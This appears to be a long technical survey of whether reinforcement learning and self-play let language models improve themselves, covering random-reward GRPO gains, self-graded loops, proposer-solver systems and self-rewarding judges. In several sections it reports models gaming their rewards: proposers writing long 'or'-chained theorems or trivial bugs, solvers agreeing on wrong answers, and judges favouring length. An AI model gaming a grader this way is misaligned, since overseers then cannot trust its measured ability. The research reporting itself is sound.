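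In one training run, pass@1 on the practice problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. A base model could solve nearly all the 2024 AIME problems that its trained version could. The base model also gave high probability to the trained version's solutions, although Yue and colleagues tested this on only two problems.

To check for guessing, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model solved 25 such grade-school problems, 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once. It solved seven on the AIME, five with sound reasoning, and one case was unclear. In programming, a solution must pass a set of tests, which is nearly impossible by luck. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the overall result, though the hand-checked samples are small.

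Less varied output explains only part of the loss. When the researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Song and colleagues saw no loss at large k when they fine-tuned a model only on those of its attempts that matched the true answers. The loss may therefore depend on the training method as well as the grades.

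Learning from a stronger model had a different effect. Yue and colleagues compared a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions with its base model, and the trained model did better at every k. We would expect this from the information argument, since the solutions came from outside the Qwen model.

Supporters of prolonged training, such as the ProRL project of 2025, reply that most experiments stop too soon and use familiar problems. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises their claim that models can discover and reinforce genuinely new solutions if given unfamiliar tasks and enough time. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would eventually let a model overtake its base model. When they increased the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored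 higher at large k.

Work from 2026 supports parts of both positions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% on a single attempt. These problems are weak evidence about the limits of ability, because the model was already close to solving them. Most of the benefit of short training came from better formatting, but longer training also modestly improved reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the insides of models and concluded that training had changed their final outputs without reshaping how they represent arithmetic errors.

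*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that both pass@1 and pass@256 improved in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of what a model can solve, provides guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. This shows that the limit can move, but the teacher supplies new information, so the result doesn't contradict the information argument.

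The survey concludes that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent on problems it can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems slightly too hard for it. The evidence for improved consistency is much stronger. All these experiments used outside checks or a teacher, which give a model more information than its own grades do, so there is little reason to expect self-graded practice to add more ability.

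### Gains from random rewards

If training mainly brings out existing skills, even a meaningless reward might work. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. It solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training. They trained it with GRPO using five different rewards:

| Reward | Attempts that earn it | Gain in percentage points |
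|---|---|---|
| True answers | Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | Those matching a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Any attempt, with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with an answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding the majority answer did only 5.7 points better than random rewards, so most of its apparent benefit did not depend on information about which answers were right.

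Part of the explanation is that the model already tended to write Python code, which it couldn't run, and predict the output. It did this in 65% of its solutions. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when it did and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards eventually made the model do this in almost all its solutions. Shao and colleagues also raised the original model's accuracy by 15 points, without any training, by making it begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python". The same sentence cut a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

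Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of clipping in GRPO. Training often makes several updates from one batch of attempts, and clipping limits how far these updates can move each token's probability from its value when the model wrote the batch. With a typical limit of 20%, updates stop encouraging a token that started at 10% once it reaches 12%. A token that started at 90% would only hit the limit at 108%, so its probability can keep rising to 100%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally on average, but according to Shao and colleagues, clipping favours tokens the model was already likely to produce. When they removed clipping, the steady gain disappeared, and performance rose in some runs and fell in others by chance.

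Researchers disagree about whether this is the main cause. *Checking the Checkers* describes two rival explanations. One is that the model had seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers. On the 2025 AIME, which postdates the model's training data, rewards not based on the true answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The other explanation is that strong models benefit whatever their family and the effect of clipping is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipping under random rewards mainly makes a model's output less varied, and argues that gains can occur without contaminated data.

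In the original experiments, random rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that random rewards can work outside the Qwen family. It trained a version of OLMo-2 on prompts in which random tokens replaced the mathematics problem, and coin tosses decided the rewards. Accuracy on separate problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, as long as the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. A Qwen and a Llama model showed the same pattern. This training contained neither real problems nor information about correct answers, so it must have brought out a skill the model already had.

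Only training on true answers caused the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions containing code to rise at first and then fall, as the model became more accurate without code. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign of real learning.

These results weaken the many claims of self-improvement that rest on one model family. When Shao and colleagues tried TTRL's majority-vote method on ten models, it consistently worked on the Qwen models and often failed on the others, though Zuo and colleagues had reported gains for a Llama model. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several families and using random rewards as a control. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu propose that training should at least beat showing the original model a few worked examples. If training on a self-graded reward beats neither random rewards nor worked examples, it hasn't been shown to teach the model anything.

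### Measuring what each round adds

Wang and colleagues, who proved the formal version of the information argument, also propose a way to detect when a loop has run out of useful material. They call it learnable information gain. After each round, they train a small language model, the proxy, on the questions and answers from that round. They then measure how well the proxy predicts the next round's text. The cost of a text x with n tokens is:

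ℓ(x) = −(1/n) × the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the proxy gives to its tokens

The learnable information gain of round t is the average cost of its text minus the average cost of the previous round's text, both according to the proxy trained on the previous round:

C_t = average ℓ over round t − average ℓ over round t−1

If the old text costs 1.2 per token and the new text 1.5, the gain is 0.3. If both rounds contain the same kind of text, it is zero. When the proxy fits the previous round perfectly, the formula becomes:

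C_t = KL(p_t ‖ p_{t−1}) + H(p_t) − H(p_{t−1})

Here p_t is the distribution of text in round t, and H is its entropy, which measures how varied the text is. KL measures the distance between distributions, as in Intuitor. The gain is large when a round's text differs from the last round's or is more varied. The proposed rule is to stop when C_t stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds.

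Wang and colleagues tested the rule on six practice methods, each running for 15 rounds with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Under every method, accuracy on MATH rose, levelled off and fell. C_t dropped below the threshold between one and four rounds before accuracy peaked. It also gave one round's warning in a test with a Llama model and another on programming. The table shows the average accuracy of the six models under different stopping rules:

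| When to stop | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| After all 15 rounds | 39.0% |
| When C_t stays low | 46.3% |
| When accuracy on separate problems stops rising | 47.0% |
| At the best round, chosen with hindsight | 47.2% |

Using C_t to decide when to stop worked almost as well as using accuracy, and it required no true answers. As in Lin's programming runs, accuracy declined even without self-grading. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy fell the most, from 43.0% to 28.9%, with the simplest of the six methods, which compared answers with the true ones. Its pass@8 fell from 75.4% to 55.6% over the same rounds, so the model became less able to find solutions, as well as less reliable.

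The measure's name overstates what it measures. C_t detects unfamiliar text, which may be neither true nor useful. A model that began to write varied nonsense would score highly, whereas epiplexity is designed to exclude randomness. By Wang and colleagues' own theorem, a closed loop never gains information about the right answers, even in the early rounds when C_t is positive and accuracy is rising, so a positive value can't mean that the model has gained such information. C_t is better for detecting that a loop has started to repeat itself than for showing that it is learning.

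Wang and colleagues also tried continuing practice with questions from public mathematics collections after C_t had run low. They chose unfamiliar questions that resembled those the model seemed to get wrong, and discarded the published solutions, so the model still had to write and grade its own. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.6% to 55.7%. Better questions, even without their answers, can evidently improve the model a little further after the loop has exhausted its own material.

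## Practising on exercises the model sets itself

Wang and colleagues extended practice by finding unfamiliar questions in public collections, but a model can also write its own. In this kind of self-play, a proposer invents exercises and a solver attempts them. Developers often train one model in both roles.

Choosing exercises is itself a skill, because a solver learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. The right difficulty also rises as the solver improves.

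### Rewarding a useful level of difficulty

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, base the proposer's reward on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

proposer reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

Taken literally, this gives the highest reward to tasks the solver almost never solves. But the system has to estimate s from a limited number of attempts, and a rare success usually won't appear among them. The last column of the table shows the average reward if the estimate comes from eight attempts.

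| True success rate | Reward if s is known exactly | Average reward with eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/100 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.53 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

With eight attempts at each task, the average reward is highest for tasks the solver gets right about 26% of the time. This fits the researchers' stated aim of favouring tasks that the solver occasionally gets right.

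### How Absolute Zero works

Each exercise in Absolute Zero combines a Python program, an input and the output that the program returns. Suppose the program squares a number and adds 1, the input is −3 and the output is 10. Hiding different parts gives three types of task:

- **Deduction:** The solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** The solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces it. Both 3 and −3 are right here, because the system checks an answer by running the program on it.
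- **Induction:** The solver sees some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that fits them. Further pairs, which the solver doesn't see, test whether its program has captured the general rule.

The researchers supplied one program, which returns its input unchanged, and the base model wrote the first exercises. After that, the proposer receives a few earlier exercises and has to write a different one. For deduction and abduction, it writes a program and an input. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.

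Python then runs the program. The system rejects the exercise if the program fails, uses a package that could damage the computer, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the system uses Python's output as the right answer, so the proposer doesn't need to supply the answer to its own exercise.

Next, the solver attempts the exercise and Python grades the attempts. The success rate determines the proposer's reward, and both roles lose points for badly formatted work. Each update trains the same weights on both roles. Since a reward for inventing a task isn't comparable with one for solving it, the system compares each reward only with the average for the same role and task type.

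Absolute Zero is an open loop, even though people write none of the later exercises, because Python provides every answer.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested how much the proposer's training mattered in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Practice raised the model's average score across programming and mathematics from 39.8% to 46.8%, with most of the gain in mathematics. When they trained only the solver, the score still rose to 45.4%, which is four-fifths of the full gain. The proposer's skill may still matter, because the two roles share weights and training the solver also changes the proposer. Showing the proposer earlier exercises mattered more than training it, since the score reached only 43.8% without them.

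### Questions without a known answer

Many questions don't come with a program that can compute the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, had a model write mathematics questions and used its own majority vote as the answer key. They started with two copies of a base model and trained them in turn, one as proposer and the other as solver. The solver answers each new question ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, then:

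proposer reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

The reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 when three or seven agree, and 0 when all ten agree. A penalty lowers the reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The trained proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver practises on those where three to seven answers agree.

This looks similar to the reward in Absolute Zero, but p measures agreement, and the share of right answers can be anywhere from zero to p. When exactly five of ten answers agree, at least half of the ten are wrong. A question can also split the vote because it is ambiguous or has no answer. R-Zero therefore favours questions on which the majority vote is less reliable. Discarding questions with very little agreement removes some of the bad ones. After practice, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 31.2% on general reasoning with this filter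 and 26.7% without it.

After three rounds, the same model's average mathematics score rose from 42.6% to 49.1%. With an untrained proposer it reached only 45.0%, so learning to choose exercises seems to have helped more here than in Absolute Zero. But a fourth round reduced the score to 46.5%. A model with 0.6 billion parameters did best after one round and then declined. Larger models improved for more rounds, but none of the three sizes tested kept improving.

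Other researchers have questioned whether a split vote is the right target. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which applies R-Zero's method to models that use tools on images, argues that a split vote is often an unreliable guide to what such a model needs to practise. A question may confuse the solver without requiring a tool, and practising on it may not improve the solver's use of tools. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead rewards the proposer when several different solvers disagree.

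### Admitting exercises and rewarding answers

Absolute Zero uses Python both to decide which exercises to admit and to grade the solver's answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two uses to find out which keeps practice stable.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model in both roles to predict the output of Python programs. Their filter accepted an exercise only if its program ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, the system accepted any exercise it could read.

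The researchers rewarded the solver in one of two ways. The outside check compared its answer with Python's output. Self-grading rewarded each answer according to the share of the solver's 16 attempts that agreed with it, a graded version of the majority-vote reward. The proposer's reward was one minus the solver's success rate. They calculated that rate from either Python's output or the output the proposer claimed its program would give.

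They ran seven of the eight possible combinations. The one they left out had the filter on, a self-graded proposer and an outside check for the solver. They also repeated the experiment in a small control language, described below.

| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Filter | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in control language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | Before practice | – | 14% | 53% |
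| Outside check | Outside check | On | 71% | 61% |
| Outside check | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Own claimed output | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Outside check | Outside check | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Own claimed output | Outside check | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Outside check | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Own claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every model improved with the filter on and collapsed with it off. Even when both roles graded themselves and Python was used only to filter the exercises, accuracy rose to 67%, almost as high as with outside checks throughout.

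That loop was not fully closed, because self-grading was stable only with outside help. Running each program twice removed exercises that had no definite right answer, without giving the solver any right answers.

With the filter off, the self-graded solvers learned to agree with themselves whether or not their answers were correct. Within about 200 steps, they were earning almost the full reward while getting almost nothing right. Pu and colleagues point out that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous exercises, so bad exercises can earn more reward than good ones.

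The solvers with an outside check failed for a different reason. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output changed from run to run. For example, Python can print the items of a set in a different order each time a program starts. A sensible prediction may then count as wrong, and the reward no longer distinguishes good reasoning from bad.

The proposer's reward may have made this worse. Pu and colleagues define it with no exception for unsolved tasks, so the proposer can earn the maximum for a program with an unpredictable output. In Absolute Zero, it would earn nothing for such a task. The claim that no reward can replace the filter therefore applies only to the rewards Pu and colleagues tested.

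The control language removes this ambiguity. Its programs combine 15 operators, such as addition and comparison, with two whole numbers, and each program gives the same result every time it runs. Without the filter, only the self-graded solvers collapsed, while those with an outside check stayed close to their starting accuracy. An exercise that divides by zero still has no right answer, but a solver's repeated answers to it can still match.

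Each score in the control language comes from 150 test problems, so its standard error is about 4 points. The falls to 38% and 18% are therefore much clearer than the gains of 7 to 10 points with the filter on.

With the filter off and a self-graded solver, an outside check on the proposer unexpectedly made the collapse in Python faster. Pu and colleagues suggest that a proposer with this check writes cleaner exercises, so the solver's attempts converge faster, whether or not they are right. The results in the control language fit this explanation less well, because the model with the outside check on its proposer ended at 38%, while the one without it fell to 18%.

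### What happens when the filter leaks

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also let a fixed share of the failed exercises through. Both roles graded themselves in these runs.

A 5% leak barely lowered accuracy on output prediction, from 67.4% to 66.8%, but it widened the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy during training from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 65.1% with a 20% leak but fell to 0.4% with a 40% leak, so a developer watching only test scores would have had little warning.

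The damage took even longer to show up in a broad average. On a mixed set of tests, the model with a 40% leak scored 32.9%, slightly above its starting score of 31.3%, even though it had lost almost all of the skill it was practising. The average fell below its starting level only when the leak reached 70%.

Pu and colleagues compare this with Rad and colleagues' theory that practice helps as long as a grader approves right answers more often than wrong ones, which means its Youden's index is above zero. Training still collapsed with a filter that admitted every valid exercise and 40% of invalid ones, which gives an index of 0.6. Pu and colleagues suggest that self-play amplifies errors because bad exercises also influence what the proposer writes next. The comparison is loose because Rad and colleagues' index measures how well a grader judges answers, not how well a filter judges exercises.

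Loosening the filter later didn't help either. In one run, the researchers kept it strict for 150 steps and then let through 5% of failed exercises. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, but at step 500 it was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% in the strict run. This is much worse than the result with a 5% leak from the start, so individual runs may vary too much to set a precise threshold for leakage.

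A strict filter can leave the solver with few new exercises. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's exercises entered the practice pool, mainly because few were at a suitable difficulty. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old exercises, and stopped improving after about 440. Pu and colleagues recommend occasionally adding tasks from outside.

The experiment used one small model and lasted at most 700 steps, so it can't show that a filter keeps self-grading stable indefinitely. Even when the exercises are valid, a solver can agree on wrong answers. When He and colleagues gave a model ordinary mathematics problems with definite answers, majority voting still collapsed after about 1,000 steps in their most stable setting. Output prediction is also a favourable case, because running a program twice takes little compute and finds bad exercises fairly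 reliably.

### Proposers that exploit their reward

An exercise can be valid and suitably difficult but still teach nothing useful. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, using Lean, a language in which a program can check mathematical proofs. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to prove theorems and a fixed set of 3,323 theorems. For each theorem that the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a related but easier one. The proposer received a higher reward for theorems that the solver rarely proved, and none for those it never proved or for the easiest 30%.

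Over a long run, the proposer learned to exploit this reward. More than 80% of its theorems ended in a chain of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original set, and their conclusions became nearly ten times as long. Proving "A or B" only requires proving one of them, so a proposer can make a theorem long and confusing without making it impossible to prove. The solver had more provable exercises than before, but they didn't help it prove more of the original theorems.

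To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the guide, in which a frozen copy of the starting model scores each exercise for how clearly it is written and how closely it relates to the unproved theorem. The proposer's reward is its difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score. With the guide, the exercises stayed similar to the original theorems in length and form.

The effect on the solver was smaller. The researchers fitted curves to the share of theorems proved at least once during training, and predicted that it would level off at 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. Changing the data used for fitting moved the prediction by about 1.1 points. Showing the proposer unproved theorems seems to have mattered more. When the proposer had neither these theorems nor the guide, self-play did no better than reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone. A proposer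 that wasn't trained at all helped at first, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of exercise it wrote.

The guide's judgement came partly from outside the model. The researchers read the exercises from a long trial run and wrote scoring instructions to penalise the faults they found. They also used examples from GPT-4.1 mini to teach the guide the required format.

With the full self-play method, the solver eventually proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. This is evidence that suitable exercises can take a model beyond what it reaches by practising directly on hard problems, at least when an outside program checks every proof. After 6.3 million attempts, the solver had also proved more of the full set of theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven because the smaller solver made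 about 1,900 attempts per original theorem, counting its attempts at exercises.

The solver can also cause the proposer to fail. With one training method, the solver's answers quickly lost their variety, so it proved a given theorem either every time or never. The proposer then received no reward for almost all of its exercises and stopped learning. Sharpening that makes a solver more consistent can therefore remove the information a proposer needs to judge difficulty.

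### Using material from outside

Proposers can also drift towards a narrow range of exercises. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, asked several models to write 1,000 queries each and measured the variety of each set with the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct kinds of query it contains. Queries written without examples scored 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11.1 for GPT-5.5. A collection of 175 existing instructions scored 20.0, and queries written with the whole collection as a starting point scored 29.1. The Vendi score doesn't measure whether the queries are useful for practice.

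Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, argue that self-play without outside material also limits what a model can know. A person with only a Python interpreter, they say, could master the language but would never learn what real software projects contain. Their system therefore builds its exercises from existing projects.

One model acts as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it explores a project, introduces a bug and weakens the tests so that they no longer detect it. It also supplies what is needed to run the tests. The system then runs the exercise to check it. For example, some tests that passed on the original code must fail on the broken version, and every changed file must contribute to the bug. As solver, the model receives the missing tests and tries to repair the code.

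The proposer's reward is −1 for an invalid bug, −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always or never fixes, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the solver's success rate. The reward is 0.775 for a bug the solver fixes one time in eight and 0.1 for one it fixes half the time, so this formula favours hard tasks more strongly than Absolute Zero's does.

Even so, with simple instructions the proposer ended up making trivial one-line changes, which taught the solver little. Wei and colleagues got better results by instructing the proposer to remove large pieces of code or undo changes from the project's history. They also made new exercises from the solver's failed repairs, which resemble programmers' mistakes.

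The trained model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of software repair. It did better than a model that practised on the same projects with descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. It also did better when it kept inventing new bugs than when it practised only on bugs from earlier rounds. The model invented its own exercises, but the projects gave it knowledge and a way to check its repairs.

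*Skill Self-Play* (2026) gives the proposer a library of skills to guide the tasks it writes. The system refines, removes or adds skills based on failed checks and the solver's results. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead builds practice tasks and their tests from documents, code and web pages. It rewrites a set of instructions and leaves the model's weights unchanged. With these instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 43.6% of the hidden tests on one benchmark, compared with 25.5% without them.

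### Predicting success and asking for help

A proposer could choose exercises more efficiently if it knew how the solver would do before the solver tried them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 programming model to predict this. When it writes an exercise, it also estimates how many of the solver's attempts will succeed, and its reward depends on the accuracy of that estimate:

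prediction reward = 1 − |actual success rate − predicted success rate|

If the model predicts five successes in eight attempts and the solver succeeds in two, the reward is 1 − 3/8, or 0.625. The untrained model predicted its own success poorly, so it had to learn this skill.

The formula rewards the proposer for accurate predictions but gives it no reason to write difficult exercises. It could earn the maximum reward by writing trivial tasks and predicting that the solver will always succeed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues say that better predictions help the model choose challenging but solvable tasks, but its instructions or another part of the system must lead it to choose them.

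The system also uses the predictions to decide when to use a stronger model. Among the exercises where every attempt failed, it picks some that the proposer predicted would be hardest and that appear least familiar to the solver. It sends these to the stronger model and trains the solver on the solutions that are correct.

These requests added less than 1.2% to the training data, and the average score on mathematics benchmarks rose by 53.8% relative to its starting level. A rise from 20% to about 31%, for example, would be an improvement of that size. Python graded the exercises and the stronger model supplied solutions that the solver couldn't find, so the result doesn't show what a model can achieve alone. It does suggest that a model can make good use of a little help if it can identify what it can't yet do.

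All these ways of judging difficulty depend on a measure of success, such as a program's output, a proof checker's result or agreement among answers. Yu and colleagues point out that creative writing and scientific hypotheses often have no such measure. Without one, a proposer can't reliably estimate how hard an exercise is for the solver, and may alternate between tasks that are too easy and tasks that are impossible.

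## Self-grading in writing, proof and other work without a mechanical check

Most of what people ask language models to write has no final answer that a program can compare with another. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable if answers can be measured against a definitive truth, and non-verifiable if the criteria are subjective, as they are for creativity. Two good stories written from the same prompt may not share any sentences, so there are no matching answers for a majority vote to count. *StoryAlign* (2026) adds that models' writing is often verbose, which makes its quality harder to check.

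Without a mechanical check, the model has to rely on its own judgement, which may be subject to the same tastes and blind spots that shaped its writing. If training has made a model likely to end every story with a neat moral, it may also rate neat morals highly.

Pang and colleagues measured how well a 3-billion-parameter model judged its own summaries and translations. The model wrote two versions of each and chose the one it judged better. The researchers compared its choices with three standard automatic scores and found correlations of 0.16 to 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These correlations are weak, though the researchers consider them a reliable signal. They may be low partly because the automatic scores measure how closely a text resembles a reference version, and so can undervalue a good summary that uses different words.

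### Practice on open-ended questions

Qi and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model gained about 10 points on Knights and Knaves puzzles by practising and grading its own answers. They also had this model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model practise on 20,000 questions from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and science questions with free-form answers. They then tested both models on problems with known answers.

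| Test | Gemma before | Gemma after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 89.2% | 89.0% | 90.2% | 90.6% |
| MATH-500 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 73.5% | 76.0% |
| Hardest MATH problems | 53.7% | 55.1% | 49.7% | 51.5% |
| Word problems with tables (TabMWP) | 84.5% | 87.4% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| Knights and Knaves | 31.0% | 33.2% | 18.1% | 17.6% |

Gemma gained only 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on TabMWP. Qi and colleagues think this is probably because open-ended questions allow many plausible but flawed lines of reasoning, which the model can't reliably tell from sound ones. They also found that gains tapered off at 40,000 questions, so more practice of the same kind wouldn't close the gap.

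The researchers caution that the experiment can't separate the effect of grading errors from the effect of a change in tasks. In the puzzle experiment, the model practised and was tested on the same kind of problem, but here it practised on a broad mixture and was tested on something else. The OpenThoughts3 questions have no automatically checkable answers, so the researchers couldn't run oracle supervision to see how much a perfect grader would have helped.

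Comparing gains in points also exaggerates the difference, because Gemma had less room to improve on most of these tests. The gain on TabMWP removed about 19% of the errors, the 10-point gain on Knights and Knaves removed 14%, and the gain on MATH-500 removed 7%. The results fit the idea that open-ended work is harder to self-grade, but they don't establish it.

### Self-rewarding language models

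Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained one model both to answer requests and to score its own answers. They fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 70B on 3,200 requests with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging answers. A model wrote the justifications and scores in the judging examples, and the researchers kept only the examples whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had.

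A separate, fixed model then wrote new requests. For each one, the model in training wrote four answers and scored each answer out of 5, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It scored each answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. They paired the highest-scoring answer to each request with the lowest-scoring one and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The improved model then wrote and scored the answers for a second round.

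On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time before this practice, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The model also became a slightly better judge, as its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rose from 78.7% before practice to 81.7% after two rounds. Earlier training on judging examples, which had been filtered using people's rankings, made a much larger difference, raising agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

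Its grades also depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them. Before the model had seen any judging examples, a different wording of the five-point scale reduced its agreement with people from 65.1% to 26.6%.

Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little or not at all. Accuracy on the grade-school problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics. It describes a later variant in which the model also judges its own judgements, but this still gives the model no outside evidence.

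### How length and self-preference distort the scores

After two rounds, the self-rewarding model's answers were 2.3 times as long as before. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) lists a bias towards long answers among the standard ways training exploits an imperfect reward. Suppose a judge adds half a point for every extra paragraph, whatever it contains. An answer that deserves 3 points but has three extra paragraphs then scores 4.5 and beats a concise answer that deserves 4. DPO treats the longer answer as the good example, so the next round's answers are longer still.

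Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the rise on AlpacaEval could partly reflect longer answers, since GPT-4 may share the preference for length. As a check, they compared pairs of answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written which, and took the majority opinion of three people on each pair. Later versions of the model had a larger advantage over one trained only on the human-written examples. That supports the automatic result, but the sample was small, the judges were the researchers, and people can prefer longer answers too.

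Model judges also favour models similar to themselves and occasionally invent criteria, according to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026). In a practice loop, one model writes all the attempts, so a general bias toward its own style favours none of them. But the attempts most typical of that style may still score highest, and training would then make the writing more uniform.

Self-preference matters more when a judge compares two different models. In the AlpacaEval comparison, it would probably have worked against the self-rewarding model, which was a Llama model, because GPT-4 was comparing that model's answers with those of GPT-4's own successor.

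*Reward Engine* (2026) notes that the order and presentation of answers can also sway a judge. To compare models directly, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair of answers in both orders and counted a tie if the verdicts disagreed. This removes the effect of order but not of length.

### Grading against a rubric

A rubric breaks a vague question, such as whether a story is good, into specific criteria. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used rubrics to train Kimi K2, a large open model it released in 2025. For tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions, the model wrote several responses, compared them in pairs against the rubrics, and ranked them to produce the reward.

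Some of the rubrics covered general qualities such as clarity, relevance and a natural conversational tone. Others were meant to prevent easy ways of impressing the grader. One forbade opening with praise for the user or the question, and another forbade any sentence that explained why the response was good. Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of request. The company acknowledges that the rules penalise hedging and disclaimers, so the model may sound more certain than it should.

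Before practice began, Moonshot trained the grader on preference data, so part of its judgement came from people. During reinforcement learning, the developers kept updating the grader with the model's attempts at tasks such as mathematics and programming, where an outside check supplied the true result. They reasoned that these updates would keep the grader's standards up to date as the model improved, and that better judgement on checkable tasks would carry over to subjective ones.

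In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on a public leaderboard, based on over 3,000 votes from people comparing models blind. Those votes reflect all of the model's training, so they can't show how much the self-grading contributed or whether the grader's skill carried over.

### Adding criteria one at a time

A fixed rubric gives a model time to learn what the grader scores highly. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Rubric Curriculum RL* when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short fiction. When they used all the criteria from the start and gave each story an absolute score, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but comparisons with the original model's stories showed no consistent improvement.

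The researchers first checked whether the model could identify its better stories. The model wrote several stories for each prompt, compared them in pairs and picked the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, judged these picks better than single unselected stories more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of stories the model picked from, and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model.

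They then used a frozen copy of the original model as the grader. For each criterion, it compared every pair of stories in a group of G attempts at the same prompt:

win rate = number of other stories the story beats / (G − 1)

Training began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps. The newest criterion counted for half the reward, and the earlier ones shared the other half equally:

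reward = ½ × win rate on the newest criterion + ½ × average win rate on the earlier ones

In a group of eight, a story might beat six of the other seven on the newest criterion and an average of three on the earlier ones. Its score would be ½ × 6/7 + ½ × 3/7, or about 0.64.

With pairwise comparison, the stories in a group can't all get the maximum reward. Each comparison has one winner, so the average win rate in a group is always one-half, however good or bad the stories are. If an absolute grader gives every story full marks, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. But the average pairwise reward stays the same whether the writing improves or gets worse, so someone has to judge the quality separately.

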